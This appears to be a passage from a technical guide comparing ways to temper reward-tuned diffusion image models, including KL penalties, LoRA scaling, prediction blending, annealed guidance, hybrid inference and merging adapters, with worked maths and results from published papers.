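A KL penalty is worth the extra work when variety matters most and a sweep shows that scaling doesn't restore it, as happened with SDXL. It also makes sense when someone will train many adapters on the same base model and reward, because they then have to search for λ only once. The penalty should cover all the sampling steps. The first values of λ to try should be far apart, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, because the best values for Jena and colleagues' two models differed by a factor of 100.

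Pulling a model back toward its base is least attractive when the base lacks the skill that training was meant to add. *GARDO* tests this by training models on prompts with one to nine objects and then asking them to draw ten, which the base model managed 1% of the time. Models trained without a penalty succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 27% under a weaker KL penalty, 9% under a stronger one, and 38% with GARDO. Scaling would probably lose some of the new skill too. For tasks like this, a selective penalty during training is the better choice if there is enough compute. One of the paper's 2,000-step runs takes roughly 220 GPU-hours, based on its figure of 49 seconds per step on eight GPUs.

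A compromise is to train once with a mild KL penalty and then sweep s. In the two-weight example with a penalty over the whole sampling run, training with λ = 0.1 and then scaling down to a KL of 0.17 keeps 40% of the reward gain. At the same KL, training directly with λ = 1 keeps 47%, and scaling the unpenalised model keeps 33%. The mild penalty therefore recovers about half of the difference between those two methods with a single training run. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Jena and colleagues report trying this.

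## Blending the two models' predictions instead of their weights

Prediction blending is meant to reproduce the results of training with other KL penalties using a single tuned model. It leaves the weights unchanged, runs both the base and tuned models at every sampling step, and mixes their predictions, with a share s from the tuned model.

### The exact statement about finished pictures

Let p₀ be the base model's distribution over pictures for some prompt, and r the reward. Under a KL penalty λ, the best distribution is the reweighted base distribution described earlier:

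p_λ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". The geometric mean of p₀ and p_λ raises each to a power and multiplies them:

p₀^(1−s) · p_λ^s ∝ p₀ · exp(s·r/λ) = p₀ · exp(r/(λ/s))

This distribution is optimal when the KL penalty is λ/s. The penalty doubles at s = 0.5, halves at s = 2, and is infinite at s = 0, which gives the base model. No other distribution with the same or smaller KL divergence from the base model has a higher average reward.

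For example, in the three-cluster table used earlier to count jumps, the base model's shares are equal, so the geometric mean at s = 0.5 is the square roots of the tuned shares (4%, 18% and 79%), rescaled to add up to 100%. That gives 13%, 28% and 59%, which matches the table's row for s = 0.5.

Scaled weights follow this family only approximately. In the two-weight example, training with λ = 10 changes the weights by (0.091, 0.011). Halving that change gives (0.045, 0.0055), close to the (0.048, 0.0055) from training with λ = 20. But halving the change from training with λ = 0.1 gives (0.45, 0.26), far from the (0.83, 0.36) for λ = 0.2.

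The identity assumes that the tuned model has reached the ideal distribution for its penalty, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Wherever the network is linear in its weights, the blend gives the same predictions as the scaled model, so it deviates from the KL-optimal path by the same amount.

If training had no penalty, the ideal model would produce a single picture, and its geometric mean with the base model would produce the same picture for every s above 0. Real runs stop before this point, and the identity can still apply to them with a different reward. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines an implicit reward, λ · log(p/p₀), where p is the tuned model's distribution. The tuned model is by definition optimal for this reward, so the geometric blend gives the best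 trade-off between the implicit reward and KL. But the implicit reward includes every fault the model has learned. If tuning made garish pictures more likely, the blend reduces that preference by the same factor as the preference for well-drawn ones.

### The error at noisy steps

A diffusion model doesn't output the probability of a picture. Its prediction at each noise level is equivalent to a score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture, which points toward more probable noisy pictures. Taking logarithms turns a geometric mean into a weighted sum, so for finished pictures the blended score is exactly right:

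score = (1 − s) · score_base + s · score_tuned

Sampling also requires the score at every noisier stage, where the formula fails. The weighted sum is the score of the geometric mean of the two noised distributions, but sampling requires the score of the geometric mean of the two clean distributions after noise has been added to it. These differ because adding noise averages over many clean pictures, and the order of averaging and taking a geometric mean matters.

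Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, derive the correct score for penalty λ:

score_λ(x_t) = score_base(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/λ) | x_t]

E is an average over the clean pictures x₀ that could have produced the noisy picture x_t under the base model. For the penalty λ/s, the correct formula has exp(s·r/λ) inside the average. The blend instead averages exp(r/λ) and then raises the result to the power s. The two formulas agree if the noisy picture determines the reward, which is roughly true near the end of sampling but not at the start.

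The size of the error is easy to work out for a clean number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose that +1 has a positive reward, −1 has a reward of 0, and λ = 1. At almost pure noise, an ideal network's estimate of the clean number is the average of its distribution. Blending the predictions therefore blends the two averages, which amounts to aiming at a certain share of +1:

| Reward for +1 | s | Tuned model's share of +1 | Correct share | Share the blend aims at |
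|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 98% | 88% | 74% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 96% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 95% | 119% |

For a mild reward and s = 0.5, the blend's error is negligible. For a strong reward, the blend stays too close to the base model early in sampling. Above s = 1 it overshoots, and at s = 3 it predicts an average that isn't between the two numbers, which no mixture of them could have.

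The error shrinks as the noise disappears, but by then the sampler has usually fixed the layout. I therefore expect the blend to get textures and colours about right but to be less reliable about how often each composition appears.

### Reinforcement Learning Guidance

Jin and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning Guidance, or RLG, because it has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with the base model in place of the unprompted prediction and the tuned model in place of the prompted one. Sampling starts from random noise. At each step, both models receive the same noisy picture, prompt and noise level, and the sampler uses

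v = (1 − s) · v_base + s · v_tuned

It then takes an ordinary step with v. Jin and colleagues used 20 steps and kept the classifier-free guidance weight fixed for each model, so only s varied.

Jin and colleagues first tested the theory on a distribution over a single number. The base distribution had 70% of its mass around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5, the reward was 0.1 times the number, and the KL penalty was 0.3. The sampled distributions closely matched the predicted ones, but the reward was mild compared with the penalty. At s = 0.5, the right-hand cluster should have about 50% of the mass, and the blend also steers samples toward a 50% share at the noisiest steps, so this setting can't reveal the error described above. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that blended scores do not guarantee samples from the blended distribution. They also note that the link to the KL penalty assumes the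 tuned model has reached the optimum, and that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train several of their models, has a different optimum.

The image experiments used tuned models that other groups released. Only two of the experiments include values of s between 0 and 1, the range that pulls a model back toward the base. One uses a Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model that Liu and colleagues tuned with Flow-GRPO to draw legible text. Its reward did not include the aesthetic score.

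| s | Text accuracy | Share of accuracy gain | 2s − s² | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 71% | 64% | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 83.8% | 86% | 84% | 5.25 |
| 1 | 88.6% | 100% | 100% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 107% | 64% | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 113% | −224% | 5.00 |

Up to s = 1, the accuracy gain follows the quadratic formula well. At s = 0.4, 60% of the aesthetic loss had appeared, compared with the 16% expected if it grew with the square of s, like the KL. Reducing s from 1 to 0.4 for this model therefore gives up 29% of the accuracy gain and recovers 40% of the aesthetic loss, a much smaller advantage than expected from the formulas for reward and KL.

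The other experiment used two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Black and colleagues had tuned with DDPO, one for larger compressed files and one for smaller ones. Jin and colleagues generated four pictures for each of 45 animal names and compared file sizes with the base model's. The large-file model kept 40% of its change in file size at s = 0.4 and 63% at s = 0.6, and the small-file model kept 45% and 65%. These changes are almost proportional to s, and they continued past s = 1. The small-file model's files went from 45% of the base size at s = 1 to 18% at s = 1.6. Training seems to have stopped well before the reward's peak, in which case pulling back toward the base model loses reward about as fast as it reduces the update.

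Most of the paper is about values above 1. On GenEval, accuracy rose from 93.2% at s = 1 to 94.35% at s = 1.4. A model for filling in missing parts of pictures rose from 0.358 to 0.368 on its preference score, from a base of 0.080. The largest test was on general picture quality, with three tuned models. Besides PickScore and the LAION aesthetic score, it used ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, the results were:

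| s | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.75 | 5.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 23.29 | 6.45 | 1.40 |
| 1.4 | 23.48 | 6.54 | 1.40 |
| 2.2 | 23.58 | 6.64 | 1.39 |
| 2.8 | 23.56 | 6.68 | 1.36 |

At s = 1.4, the blend had a higher PickScore than the tuned model for 75% of prompts. But PickScore was the reward used for fine-tuning, and ImageReward did not improve. The tuned model had a higher ImageReward than the base model for 83% of prompts, while the blend at s = 2.4 did so for only 78%. Jin and colleagues collected no human votes and did not measure diversity, so their results don't show whether values of s above 1 make different seeds look more alike.

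The gains from raising s above 1 are smaller for SDXL, whose PickScore rose only from 22.69 to 22.71. Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned on image pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), improved on every score, with ImageReward rising from 0.20 to 0.32 at s = 2.4. Its tuned model had moved only a little from the base, which leaves more room for extrapolation.

Jin and colleagues compared RLG only with the base and tuned models. They did not scale any weights, so their results don't show whether changing the weights with the same s would have done as well.

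### Diffusion Blend's control of the KL penalty

Cheng and colleagues, who released a first version of their paper in 2025, start from the exact score and ask which approximation makes the blend correct. In the formula above, the correction to the base score contains the logarithm of an average of exponentials. They replace it with the plain average:

∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/λ) | x_t] ≈ ∇ E[r(x₀)/λ | x_t]

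The right-hand side is proportional to 1/λ. Changing the penalty from λ to λ/s therefore multiplies the correction by s, and the drift of the sampling process becomes

f_(λ/s) ≈ (1 − s) · f_base + s · f_tuned

This is the same weighted sum as in RLG. The sampler takes a step with the blended drift and adds fresh noise, though Cheng and colleagues note that other samplers, such as DDIM, work too.

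Cheng and colleagues also bound the error of replacing the average of exponentials. The bound is small if the noisy picture almost determines the reward, and it shrinks toward the end of sampling. It grows as λ falls, and they warn that the method might fail for a much smaller penalty. Part of the error cancels because the blend uses the tuned model's actual prediction. The remaining error is s times the error at λ minus the error at λ/s. In the example with +1 and −1, a reward of 4 and s = 0.5, the cancellation removes about half of the first term, but the blend's push toward +1 is only 63% of the correct one.

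The experiment on KL control tuned a rank-4 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with λ = 0.1, using DPOK, a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty. The theory requires the runs to converge, so training used only 25 prompts about coloured objects, such as "an orange colored sandwich". GPT-4 wrote 1,000 similar test prompts with new combinations of colours and objects.

The blend was compared with models retrained from scratch at the penalties it is supposed to imitate. At s = 0.2, for example, the blend should match a model trained with λ = 0.5, and at s = 2 one trained with λ = 0.05. The blend's average reward on the test prompts stayed close to that of the retrained models. Their images also looked alike for s from 0.2 to 2. In some cases, the blend with s above 1 drew the right colour where the retrained model still drew the wrong one.

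This is a better test of the KL identity than RLG's, because the retrained models are the target the theory specifies. It is still narrow, because the prompts cover a single skill and the reported comparison is a plot of the trained reward. Matching the average reward doesn't establish that the two distributions match, since a blend could reach the same reward with a different amount of variety in its outputs.

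Cheng and colleagues did not use weight interpolation as a baseline for KL control. They compared blending predictions with averaging weights only in the variant that combines several rewards, where blending did better.

### DeRaDiff's blend of bell curves

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, apply the geometric mean to each sampling step instead of to the score. With a noise-adding sampler, the base model draws the next noisy picture from a bell curve with centre μ_base and variance σ²_base, and the tuned model uses μ_tuned and σ²_tuned. The geometric mean of two bell curves is another bell curve, with

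1/σ²_new = (1 − s)/σ²_base + s/σ²_tuned

μ_new = σ²_new · [(1 − s) · μ_base/σ²_base + s · μ_tuned/σ²_tuned]

At each step, the method computes guided predictions from both models, converts each into a mean and a variance, combines them with these formulas, and samples the next noisy image.

The base and tuned models normally share a noise schedule, so their variances are equal and the formulas reduce to μ_new = (1 − s)μ_base + sμ_tuned with the variance unchanged. Since the mean μ is a linear function of the prediction, this is again the weighted sum of predictions. All three methods therefore usually do the same thing at each step and differ only in their justification and sampler.

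The update from Manujith and colleagues is exact for one step, as they claim, but the product of all the steps is not the geometric mean of the finished distributions. They call this part a stepwise approximation. The method has the same error at noisy steps as the other two.

They restrict the theorem to s between 0 and 1 because the new variance might not be positive when s is above 1. If the two models have equal variances, it is positive for every s. So the worse pictures they report above 1 must have another cause, probably the overshoot in the early steps and the faults already present in the tuned model.

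They tuned SDXL at six penalties from 500 to 10,000 with Diffusion-DPO, which trains on pairs of pictures in which people preferred one. These penalties are on a different scale from those in Cheng and colleagues' work. They then used each tuned model in turn as the anchor, blending it with the base model and comparing the result with each of the other five on 500 prompts. For the 15 pairs with s between 0 and 1, the average error was 0.15% of the mean score for PickScore, 0.27% for HPSv2 and 0.43% for the CLIP score.

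These small errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the scores hardly change between penalties. The table gives the results for the anchor trained at λ = 2,000, which itself scores 0.2313 on PickScore and 0.2921 on HPSv2.

| Target λ | s | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, blend | HPSv2, retrained | HPSv2, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
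| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

Over the three targets with s below 1, the blend's average PickScore error is 0.00023. Assuming that every target scores the same as the unchanged anchor gives an error of 0.00027. On HPSv2, the blend's error is 0.0006, against 0.0011 for the same assumption. So for this anchor, PickScore is a weak test of whether the blend imitates the right model.

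In a second experiment, which addresses reward hacking more directly, Manujith and colleagues used three models they describe as severely, moderately and mildly reward-hacked, trained with penalties of 250, 500 and 750, and a healthy model trained with a penalty of 2,000. They blended each hacked model's predictions with the base model's to imitate the healthy model, then measured the FID between the blend's images and the healthy model's, where lower is closer.

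| Penalty of hacked model | s used | FID before blending | FID after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The severely hacked model moved much closer to the healthy one, which supports pulling back by blending. But all three end at an FID near 50, where the mildly hacked model started. FID is biased upward when computed from small sets of images, and each figure comes from 1,000 prompts, so much of the remaining distance could be sampling error. The test didn't measure the FID between two batches from the healthy model, which would show how large that error is. It also didn't measure the FID of the base model alone. At s = 0.125 the blend is mostly the base model, so part of the improvement may come from moving close to it.

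DeRaDiff also compares its results with retrained models, not with scaled adapters. None of these three papers compares prediction blending with weight interpolation for adjusting the strength of a single tuned model.

### The cost of a second model

Blending predictions takes two network calls per step, while a scaled model takes one. Classifier-free guidance doubles both counts, so at RLG's 20 steps each picture takes 80 calls instead of 40. Cheng and colleagues measured 5.46 seconds per picture with one model and 11.11 seconds with two.

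If the tuned model is a LoRA adapter on the base model, blending needs little extra memory, because the software can keep one copy of the base weights and switch the adapter on and off between calls. Two fully fine-tuned checkpoints need twice the memory of one.

Blending takes little computing time compared with retraining. Manujith and colleagues needed about 336 GPU-hours to tune SDXL at one penalty. Blending added 5.65 seconds per picture on the model Cheng and colleagues timed, so 336 GPU-hours would cover the extra time for about 214,000 pictures, or fewer with SDXL, which is slower. Blending therefore makes sense for finding a good penalty, after which one new training run gives a model that takes no longer to sample from than the base. Doubling the sampling time is harder to justify for a service that generates millions of pictures.

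Cheng and colleagues also avoid the second call by having the sampler use only one model at each step, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the blending weights. They prove that with infinitely many small steps this gives the same distribution as the blend. In their tests on combining rewards, this method took 5.64 seconds per picture and scored nearly as well as the blend. They rule it out for KL control because one of the weights is negative when s is above 1. For s between 0 and 1 neither weight is negative, so the sampler could use the tuned model with probability s and the base model otherwise, though they did not test this. Changing the blending weight over the steps on a schedule, as the next section describes, can also save calls.

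Blending has one practical advantage over scaling. It runs each model in full, so tuned biases, separately trained layers, DoRA's learned magnitudes and a tuned text encoder need no special treatment. The two models don't need matching weights, as long as they work on the same kind of noisy image and their predictions can be converted to the same form.

Anyone with an adapter can test whether the second model call makes a difference by computing three predictions on noisy images from a sampling run: the base model's, the tuned model's, and that of the model with weights θ₀ + sΔ. The test measures the gap between the scaled model's prediction and the blend of the other two. If the prediction varies smoothly with s, this gap is roughly proportional to s(1 − s), so s = 0.5 is the best value to test. If the gap is only a few per cent of the difference between the base and tuned predictions, the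 two methods will probably produce nearly the same images, and scaling needs half the compute. If the gap is large, a sweep of both methods on the same seeds, measuring held-out reward and diversity, would supply the comparison missing from the three papers.

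## Using the tuned weights for only part of the sampling

A single scale s or a blend with a constant weight pulls the model back toward the base by the same fraction at every denoising step. This is a poor fit if reward tuning damaged only some of the steps. The sampler can instead use the base weights for those steps and the tuned weights for the rest. Early steps mostly settle the layout, and late steps add texture and colour, so the damage is probably in the early steps if the model draws the same composition for every seed, and in the late steps if its pictures are varied but garish.

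### Why the noisy steps choose the layout

Jena and colleagues support this with a simplified case in which the model can produce only a finite set of images. Partway through sampling, the noisy picture is one of these images multiplied by α_t, plus noise with standard deviation σ_t. The possible noisy pictures form one cloud per image, and the average distance between the centres of the clouds is

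m_t = α_t · m₀

where m₀ is the average distance between the clean images. At the start of sampling α_t is close to 0, so the clouds lie almost on top of each other and the noisy picture could still become any of the images. Near the end α_t is close to 1, the clouds are far apart compared with the noise, and the picture already belongs to one of them.

The formula also suggests why layout is decided before detail. Suppose two clouds separate once the distance between their centres equals the noise level σ_t. Two images with different layouts differ in many pixels and might be 100 units apart, so they separate when α_t/σ_t reaches 0.01. Two images that differ only in fur texture might be 2 units apart, so they separate only when the ratio reaches 0.5. These distances are invented, and the argument gives only the order of the decisions, not the steps at which they happen.

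Jena and colleagues checked this by simulating the earlier example of a number close to +1 or −1. Repeated samples from one very noisy value landed near both +1 and −1, while samples from a value with little noise stayed near just one of them.

They conclude that a remedy for lost variety should restrain the model strongly in the early steps and weakly in the late ones. KL penalties and LoRA scaling restrain every step, which they call indiscriminate regularization. They see another drawback in restraining the late steps, which keeps the base model's style even where people prefer the new one.

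### Switching the adapter on or off partway

Clark and colleagues tested which sampling steps need the adapter. In one test, they ran the base model for the early part of a 50-step run and used the adapter only for the last M steps, with M set to 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. The images hardly changed until M reached 10 to 20. In the opposite test, they used the adapter for the first M steps and then turned it off, and found that the early steps benefited from it too.

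This is surprising because the training method computed gradients through only the last K steps. But every step uses the same weights, so a change learned at the end of the run also changes the predictions at the beginning. Training doesn't check those early changes directly. Clark and colleagues also compared the gradient through the last step alone with gradients through longer stretches, and found the two nearly at right angles when the stretch was longer than 30 steps. Training through the last step therefore seems to push the weights in a direction unrelated to the gradient through the whole run. However, the long gradients may themselves be unreliable, since they tend to explode.

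Clark and colleagues judged both tests by looking at sample images and did not report reward or diversity scores. The tests show that the adapter acts throughout sampling, but not how much each part of the run contributes to reward or diversity.

### Annealed importance guidance

Jena and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one, which they call annealed importance guidance. At each step, both models predict from the same noisy picture, and the sampler uses

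γ(t) · base + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned

This is a prediction blend whose weight changes during the run. The base model's share γ(t) falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished picture. If T is the highest noise level, the tuned model's share is

1 − γ(t) = ((T − t)/T)^p

With p = 1 the tuned share rises linearly, and a larger p keeps it low for longer. Jena and colleagues tried seven values of p from 1 to 5 and used p = 2 for their sample pictures. The table assumes the sampler spaces its steps evenly in t.

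| Part of the run completed | Tuned share, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The name comes from annealed importance sampling, which reaches a difficult distribution by passing through easier ones. Here the distribution at each noise level is a geometric mean of the base and tuned models' distributions. In theory, sampling should end at the tuned model's collapsed distribution. I think variety survives because sampling falls short of that target, since the last steps can't change a picture's layout much and each picture keeps roughly the layout the base model gave it.

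Annealed guidance gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than uniform scaling or a KL penalty for the models trained on PickScore, on both base models and all diversity measures. Its lead was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2. Annealed guidance also had higher CLIP scores than uniform scaling on PartiPrompts and on three of the four HPSv2 prompt categories. Uniform scaling did better on the fourth, photos, because annealed guidance kept more of the tuned model's cartoon look.

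The photo result points to a weakness that the trade-off curves don't show, because they use the trained reward. The tuned model almost fully determines the last steps, so any garish texture it has learned appears at close to full strength. Diversity may also look slightly better than it is, because Jena and colleagues used the same starting noise for every method, and a picture that keeps the base model's layout for its seed is likely to be close to the base picture it is compared with.

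In the user study mentioned earlier, participants saw a web page with a prompt and two sets of nine pictures, one from annealed guidance and one from the unregularised tuned model. Each set was drawn at random from 50 pictures, and participants chose the better set or answered "equal". They averaged about 42 votes each. They strongly preferred annealed guidance for diversity and quality, and alignment with the prompt did not suffer. Some people voted far more than others, but giving every participant equal weight left the trends almost unchanged.

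The study is good evidence that annealed guidance repairs a collapsed model, because repetition is easy to see in nine pictures side by side. But the study did not test uniform scaling, which might also have easily beaten the collapsed model, so only the automatic scores are evidence that annealed guidance is better than scaling.

Jena and colleagues also note a limit of their method, which assumes that every layout the base model might choose has a high-reward version nearby. They expect this to hold for changes of style, but not always for the number of objects, their positions or their attributes. In their experiments, quality improved greatly, but alignment with the prompt did not improve significantly.

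Using the tuned weights for only part of the sampling can lose most of the reward gain. In the three-cluster distribution used earlier to count jumps, ideal tuning raises the average reward from 3.00 to 4.37, mostly by moving points into the right-hand cluster. If the base model chose the cluster for every point and the tuned model only adjusted positions within it, each cluster would move half a unit to the right and the average reward would reach 3.25. This would keep all the variety between clusters but only 18% of the reward gain.

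NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion with DRaFT+*, a guide for its NeMo-Aligner training toolkit, describes annealed guidance as a sampling option. The user lists one or more weight types: `base`, `draft` for the tuned model, or `power_` followed by a value of p for annealed guidance. The example command, `draft,base,power_2.0`, requests samples from the tuned model, the base model and a blend with p = 2. DRaFT+ also trains with a KL penalty, so this setup limits departure from the base model during both training and sampling.

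### Hybrid inference uses the opposite order

In *MixGRPO*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead use the base weights for the last part of sampling. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on several rewards at once with a form of GRPO and report that reward hacking tends to appear late in training. To counter it, they use the tuned model for the first part of sampling and the original model for the rest. They call this hybrid inference and credit the idea to a comment on Flow-GRPO's GitHub page. One sentence in the paper says that the initial steps have a high signal-to-noise ratio, which is true of the last steps, but the rest of the paper treats the initial steps as the noisy ones, so the order is fairly clear.

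| Steps run with tuned weights | HPSv2.1 | Share of HPSv2.1 gain | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.313 | 0% | 0.226 | 1.089 | 3.369 |
| first 20% | 0.342 | 52% | 0.233 | 1.372 | 3.386 |
| first 40% | 0.356 | 77% | 0.235 | 1.539 | 3.395 |
| first 60% | 0.362 | 88% | 0.236 | 1.598 | 3.407 |
| first 80% | 0.366 | 95% | 0.238 | 1.610 | 3.411 |
| 100% | 0.369 | 100% | 0.238 | 1.607 | 3.378 |

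Li and colleagues used the tuned weights for the first 80% of the sampling run. Using them for the last fifth as well adds 0.003 to HPSv2.1 but removes about four fifths of the gain in UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward is the best check in the table because it was probably not a training reward; the paper lists only the other three for a similar run. The samples shown in the paper also look best at 80%, but Li and colleagues report no diversity measure for these settings and don't compare them with a scaled update or annealed guidance.

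The first fifth of the steps accounts for roughly half the gain in HPSv2.1. This counts against using the base model for the early steps, at least for this generator. Training results in the same paper are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues trained only the first four of 25 steps, HPSv2.1 still rose to 0.354, compared with 0.367 when the trained window moved through the run. The training results are weaker evidence about the early steps, because training those steps also changes the weights that the late steps use.

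A likely reason to use the base model for the last steps is to avoid unwanted textures. Li and colleagues note that adding too much noise at each sampling step leaves grain in the pictures, and that PickScore and HPSv2.1 can then favour low-level textures over coherent structure. If those textures form in the late steps, the base model can produce clean ones instead, on a layout that the tuned model has already improved.

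The training schedule may also matter. With the default settings, the trained window covers four steps and moves forward one step every 25 iterations, for at most 300 iterations. By my count it reaches only step 15 of 25, so training never directly adjusts the last ten steps. Hybrid inference switches off the tuned weights during those last ten steps. Annealed guidance does something similar for Jena and colleagues' models. They were trained through only the last step, and annealed guidance uses the base model for the early steps. In both cases the base model takes over where training adjusted the sampling least directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the idea of hybrid inference came from a discussion of Flow-GRPO, which trains on all the steps.

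Annealed guidance and hybrid inference also address different faults. Using the base model for the early steps restores variety in layout and preserves the learned style. Using it for the late steps removes texture faults, but if the tuned model always produces the same composition, the images will still have that composition. The contact sheet from a sweep of s can show which fault a model has.

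### Changing the LoRA scale during sampling

Annealed guidance needs two network calls on most steps, but a sampler can skip a model when its share of the combined prediction is negligible. With a 5% cutoff, the sampler averages about 1.75 calls per step at p = 2 and 1.44 at p = 5. Classifier-free guidance doubles these counts.

With a LoRA adapter, one call per step is enough. The user lets the scale depend on the step:

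θ_t = θ₀ + s_t · Δ, with s_t = ((T − t)/T)^p

This gives nearly the same predictions as annealed guidance where the network is nearly linear in its weights. Comparing the scaled model's prediction with the blend, as in the previous section, shows how good the approximation is. The comparison should cover several noise levels, because the network may be close to linear at some and far from it at others.

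The quadratic formula gives a rough estimate of the KL, assuming that every step contributes equally to the tuned model's KL. With p = 2, the average of s_t² over the run is 0.2, so the KL falls to about 20% of its full value. A uniform s of 0.45 gives about the same total KL, but half of it comes from the first half of the run, where the layout forms, compared with only 3% under the schedule.

A hard switch needs no approximation, because s_t is always 0 or 1 and each step uses exactly the base or the tuned model. It also works with fully fine-tuned checkpoints. Each checkpoint runs in one block of steps, so a user who can't fit both in memory can finish the first block for a whole batch and then load the other model.

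The adapter has to stay unfused, because fusing it fixes the scale for the whole run. If the text encoder was also tuned, the user has to encode the prompt with both versions and switch between the results, because the pipeline normally encodes it only once, before the first step. Logging the scale at every step helps catch accidental schedules like the one caused by the Diffusers bug described earlier, which applied 0.5 at the first step and 1.0 afterwards.

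Several papers build adapters that vary with the noise level, though for purposes other than reward tuning. *TimeStep Master* (2025) first trains a separate adapter for each interval of noise levels, so the sampler can switch between them, and then combines several such adapters at each step. *T-LoRA* (2025), which teaches a model a new concept from a single picture, prevents overfitting by giving the adapter a smaller rank at noisy steps and a larger one at late steps, the same direction as annealed guidance. *LoRA-Diffusion* (2026) does the opposite, with scales of 1.0 for the early third of the steps, 0.5 for the middle third and 0.25 for the late third.

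*T-LoRA* and *LoRA-Diffusion* both assume that early steps handle structure and late steps handle detail, but they use opposite schedules. A user therefore can't infer from that assumption alone whether to raise or lower s during sampling. These adapters were also trained with their schedules, whereas a reward-tuned adapter was trained at full strength throughout.

None of these papers tests a graded LoRA scale on a reward-tuned generator, so the user has to run a sweep. A small sweep could split sampling into two halves and try scales of 0, 0.5 and 1 in each, for nine settings in total. Three of these use the same scale throughout, and an ordinary sweep already covers them. With 100 prompts and eight seeds, the other six require 4,800 more images. If a non-uniform setting beats the uniform ones on both held-out reward and diversity, a finer search around it is worthwhile.

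The chosen schedule should then be tested on new prompts of different kinds. *CoCA* (2025), which studies how to divide the reward among denoising steps during reinforcement learning, tried a fixed rule that gave the early steps more credit. The rule brought slight gains but did not generalize well across diverse prompts. A sampling schedule could likewise work well for portraits, where most changes are stylistic, but give worse results on prompts that ask for a particular number of objects.

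## Merging adapters trained on different rewards

Someone who tunes the same base model on two rewards, in two separate runs, ends up with two updates and can give each its own scale:

θ = θ₀ + s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂

Collecting the base weights turns this into a weighted average of three models:

θ = (1 − s₁ − s₂) · θ₀ + s₁ · (θ₀ + Δ₁) + s₂ · (θ₀ + Δ₂)

If the two scales s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, the base model has no share in the result, which is a weight soup, an average of the tuned models only. If they add up to less than 1, the base model keeps a positive share, and the result is a soup pulled back toward the base. For example, scales of 0.3 and 0.3 give the equal soup with its update multiplied by s = 0.6. The sum s₁ + s₂ sets the strength of the update, and s₁/(s₁ + s₂) sets the first adapter's share of it. A sum above 1 gives the base model a negative share. When both scales are 1, that share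 is −1 and the update is twice that of the equal soup.

Even a soup whose scales add up to 1 runs each update at reduced strength. Under the quadratic approximation, its KL from the base model is

KL = s₁²K₁ + s₂²K₂ + s₁s₂ · Δ₁ᵀFΔ₂

where K₁ and K₂ are the KLs of the two tuned models. If the updates change the predictions in unrelated ways, the last term is zero. An equal soup of two such updates, each with a KL of 1, has a KL of 0.5, the same as one adapter scaled to about 0.71. A soup can therefore look healthier than both its parents simply because it is closer to the base.

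### Averaging the updates, not the factors

Averaging two LoRA updates means averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Averaging the factors is tempting because it keeps the rank and the file size, but it gives something else:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging two adapters' A and B matrices separately leaves each adapter's own update at a quarter of its strength instead of half, because halving both matrices scales their product by s² = 1/4. It also adds two cross terms that pair one adapter's B with the other's A, a combination that was not used in either training run.

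The harm from averaging the factors depends on how similar they are, and two adapters can hold the same update in very different factors. The rank-1 adapter from the earlier example, with B = (4, 2) and A = (1, 2), encodes the update [4 8; 2 4], and so does an adapter with B = (−4, −2) and A = (−1, −2). Their average should be that same update, but averaging the factors gives zeros in both matrices, which erases it. If both adapters have the same A, the four terms combine into ½(B₁A + B₂A), the exact average. LoRA training usually starts from a random A. Averaging the factors of two runs that start from the same A and change it little gives nearly the exact average, but this is probably not true of runs with different seeds.

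Concatenating the ranks avoids the problem. The user places the two B matrices side by side, stacks the two A matrices, and applies the scales to B only:

B = [s₁B₁  s₂B₂], A = [A₁; A₂], so BA = s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Ban and colleagues merged two FLUX.2 [dev] adapters this way, each with rank 64 and alpha 128. The merged adapter has rank 128, so they raised alpha to 256 to keep alpha/rank at 2. With alpha left at 128, the merged adapter would have run at half strength. If the adapters have different alpha/rank factors, multiplying each B by its own factor and setting the merged factor to 1 is safest. The merged file is as large as the two originals together. Loading both adapters and giving each a weight in `set_adapters` produces the same sum without a new file.

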